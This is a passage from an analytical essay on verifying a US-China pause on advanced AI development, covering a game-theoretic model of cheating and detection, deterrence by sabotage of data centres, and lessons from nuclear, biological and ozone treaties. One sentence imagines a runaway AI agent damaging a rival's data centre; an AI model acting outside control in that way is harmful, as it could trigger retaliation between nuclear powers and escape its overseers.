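Gan's idea is more useful than his dates. His payoffs depend on how much a country values survival and how much it values control, and he says no evidence guides either value. Small changes in the assumptions also have large effects. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, cooperation is possible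 only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart it even after catching the follower cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower.

A 32% chance of detection is also much lower than most governments would want. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A 90% chance of catching a breakout in time would require about six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

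Gan is too pessimistic about Plan A in another way, because he assumes that a cheat can use its whole research programme, including the compute it added during the pause. Under Plan A those chips would be in audited data centres, and a secret project would have only the few that inspectors had missed. But if a government expelled the inspectors and seized the data centres, it would have all the new chips at once. Plan A's kill switches are meant for this case, and Gan's results suggest that a five-year pause would need them or something similar. The alternative is to stop building data centres, which American companies would hate even more.

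### Could threats replace inspections?

The AI strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the US and China deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If China saw that an American project was about to give the US complete dominance, it would disable the project, and the US would do the same to China. The sabotage could escalate from a hidden change to the software to a missile strike on a data centre. Knowing this, neither government would try for dominance.

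This is attractive because it needs no treaty or inspectors, and the two countries already spy on each other. The threat also has some force even if no one announces it, because a frightened government might attack anyway.

But deterrence needs good information as much as a treaty does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a data centre close to producing superintelligence looks much like one that answers customers' questions. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on a rumour could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage might also fail, because a company can keep copies of a model in many places. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger nuclear programme in secret. If a runaway AI agent damaged a rival's data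 centre, the rival might mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate.

Threats seem more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. Under Plan A, both governments would know in advance which data centres the other could destroy and what would justify doing so. That is still frightening, but it makes mistakes less likely than threats without an agreement would.

### What happened to earlier agreements?

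The US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while they were enemies. In 1972 they capped their missile launchers and promised not to interfere with the satellites that counted them. They didn't agree to regular inspections on each other's soil until 1987, in a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles. American inspectors then watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. This kind of factory monitoring is a good model for chip factories.

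American satellites also caught the Soviets building an illegal radar station near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989, but the delay did little harm because one radar station didn't change the nuclear balance. Both sides had thousands of warheads, so neither could win by hiding a few more. A six-year delay might do much more harm in an AI breakout, because it is far longer than any catch-up time in Gan's model.

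These treaties didn't last forever, either. Alexander notes that Russia suspended the last one, New START, in 2023 and that it expired in 2026, so he thinks an AI agreement should aim to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 never took effect. The US, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and to give up its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

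The US and China could easily get stuck in the same way. China might reasonably want America's advantage to shrink before it lets in inspectors, while Washington would want inspectors in place before it gave anything up. Plan A addresses this by letting China catch up. MIRI's draft leaves the problem to negotiators.

The convention banning biological weapons is the most worrying precedent. It came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but built a huge secret weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

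AI is like biology, and unlike missiles, in that the same building can be used for innocent or forbidden work. But a large AI project, unlike a germ laboratory, needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips from a handful of factories, so a treaty with inspections would have a much better chance than the Biological Weapons Convention did. Pasechnik's defection also shows how much inspectors can depend on a single defector.

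The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was far more successful, and every country joined. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, poorer countries received money to help them comply, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI. Plan A is meant to make up for this by offering other countries access to the AIs and a share of the wealth they create, and its slowdown would still allow enormous growth. MIRI's halt would offer less to anyone who doesn't already fear superintelligence.

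### Would Chinese central control help?

The Montreal Protocol also shows how China might behave. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Private companies had used the gas because it was cheap, and local officials had failed to stop them. As far as anyone knows, the central government hadn't ordered the violations.

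An AI pause might work similarly. Once Beijing decided to comply, it could order DeepSeek and Alibaba to stop training without worrying about lawsuits, lobbying or an election. It could also make local officials' promotions depend on finding hidden data centres. The American government would have more trouble, because companies could challenge its orders in court and Congress might not pass the necessary law.

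But the same powers would help Beijing hide a breakout. The state can take chips from private companies, forbid staff to travel and keep newspapers from asking questions. The secret project in Shenzhen had finished its prototype chipmaking machine months before Reuters revealed it. The US can keep secrets too, as the Manhattan Project showed, but a large American AI project would probably be harder to hide today because so many journalists, rival companies and members of Congress would be looking for it.

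Americans would therefore mostly fear that China was cheating in secret, while Chinese leaders would mostly fear that America would walk out. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, less than three years after Obama made it, and Iran had no way to hold him to it. Inspections would help with the American fear. Giving Beijing something the next president couldn't take back, such as published research or a kill switch, would help with the Chinese one.

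China's central government also has less control than it appears to from Washington. Beijing apparently didn't know that DeepSeek was sending police data to an American company. If inspectors found an illegal training run in Hangzhou, they might not know whether Xi had ordered it or a founder had hidden it from him. The Americans and Soviets had a standing commission where they could discuss suspected violations in private, and an AI agreement would need one too. It would have to work quickly, because in Gan's example each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

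Chinese leaders might benefit from the inspections themselves. A foreign inspector doesn't work for a Chinese ministry or laboratory, so could tell Beijing what its own people were afraid to report.
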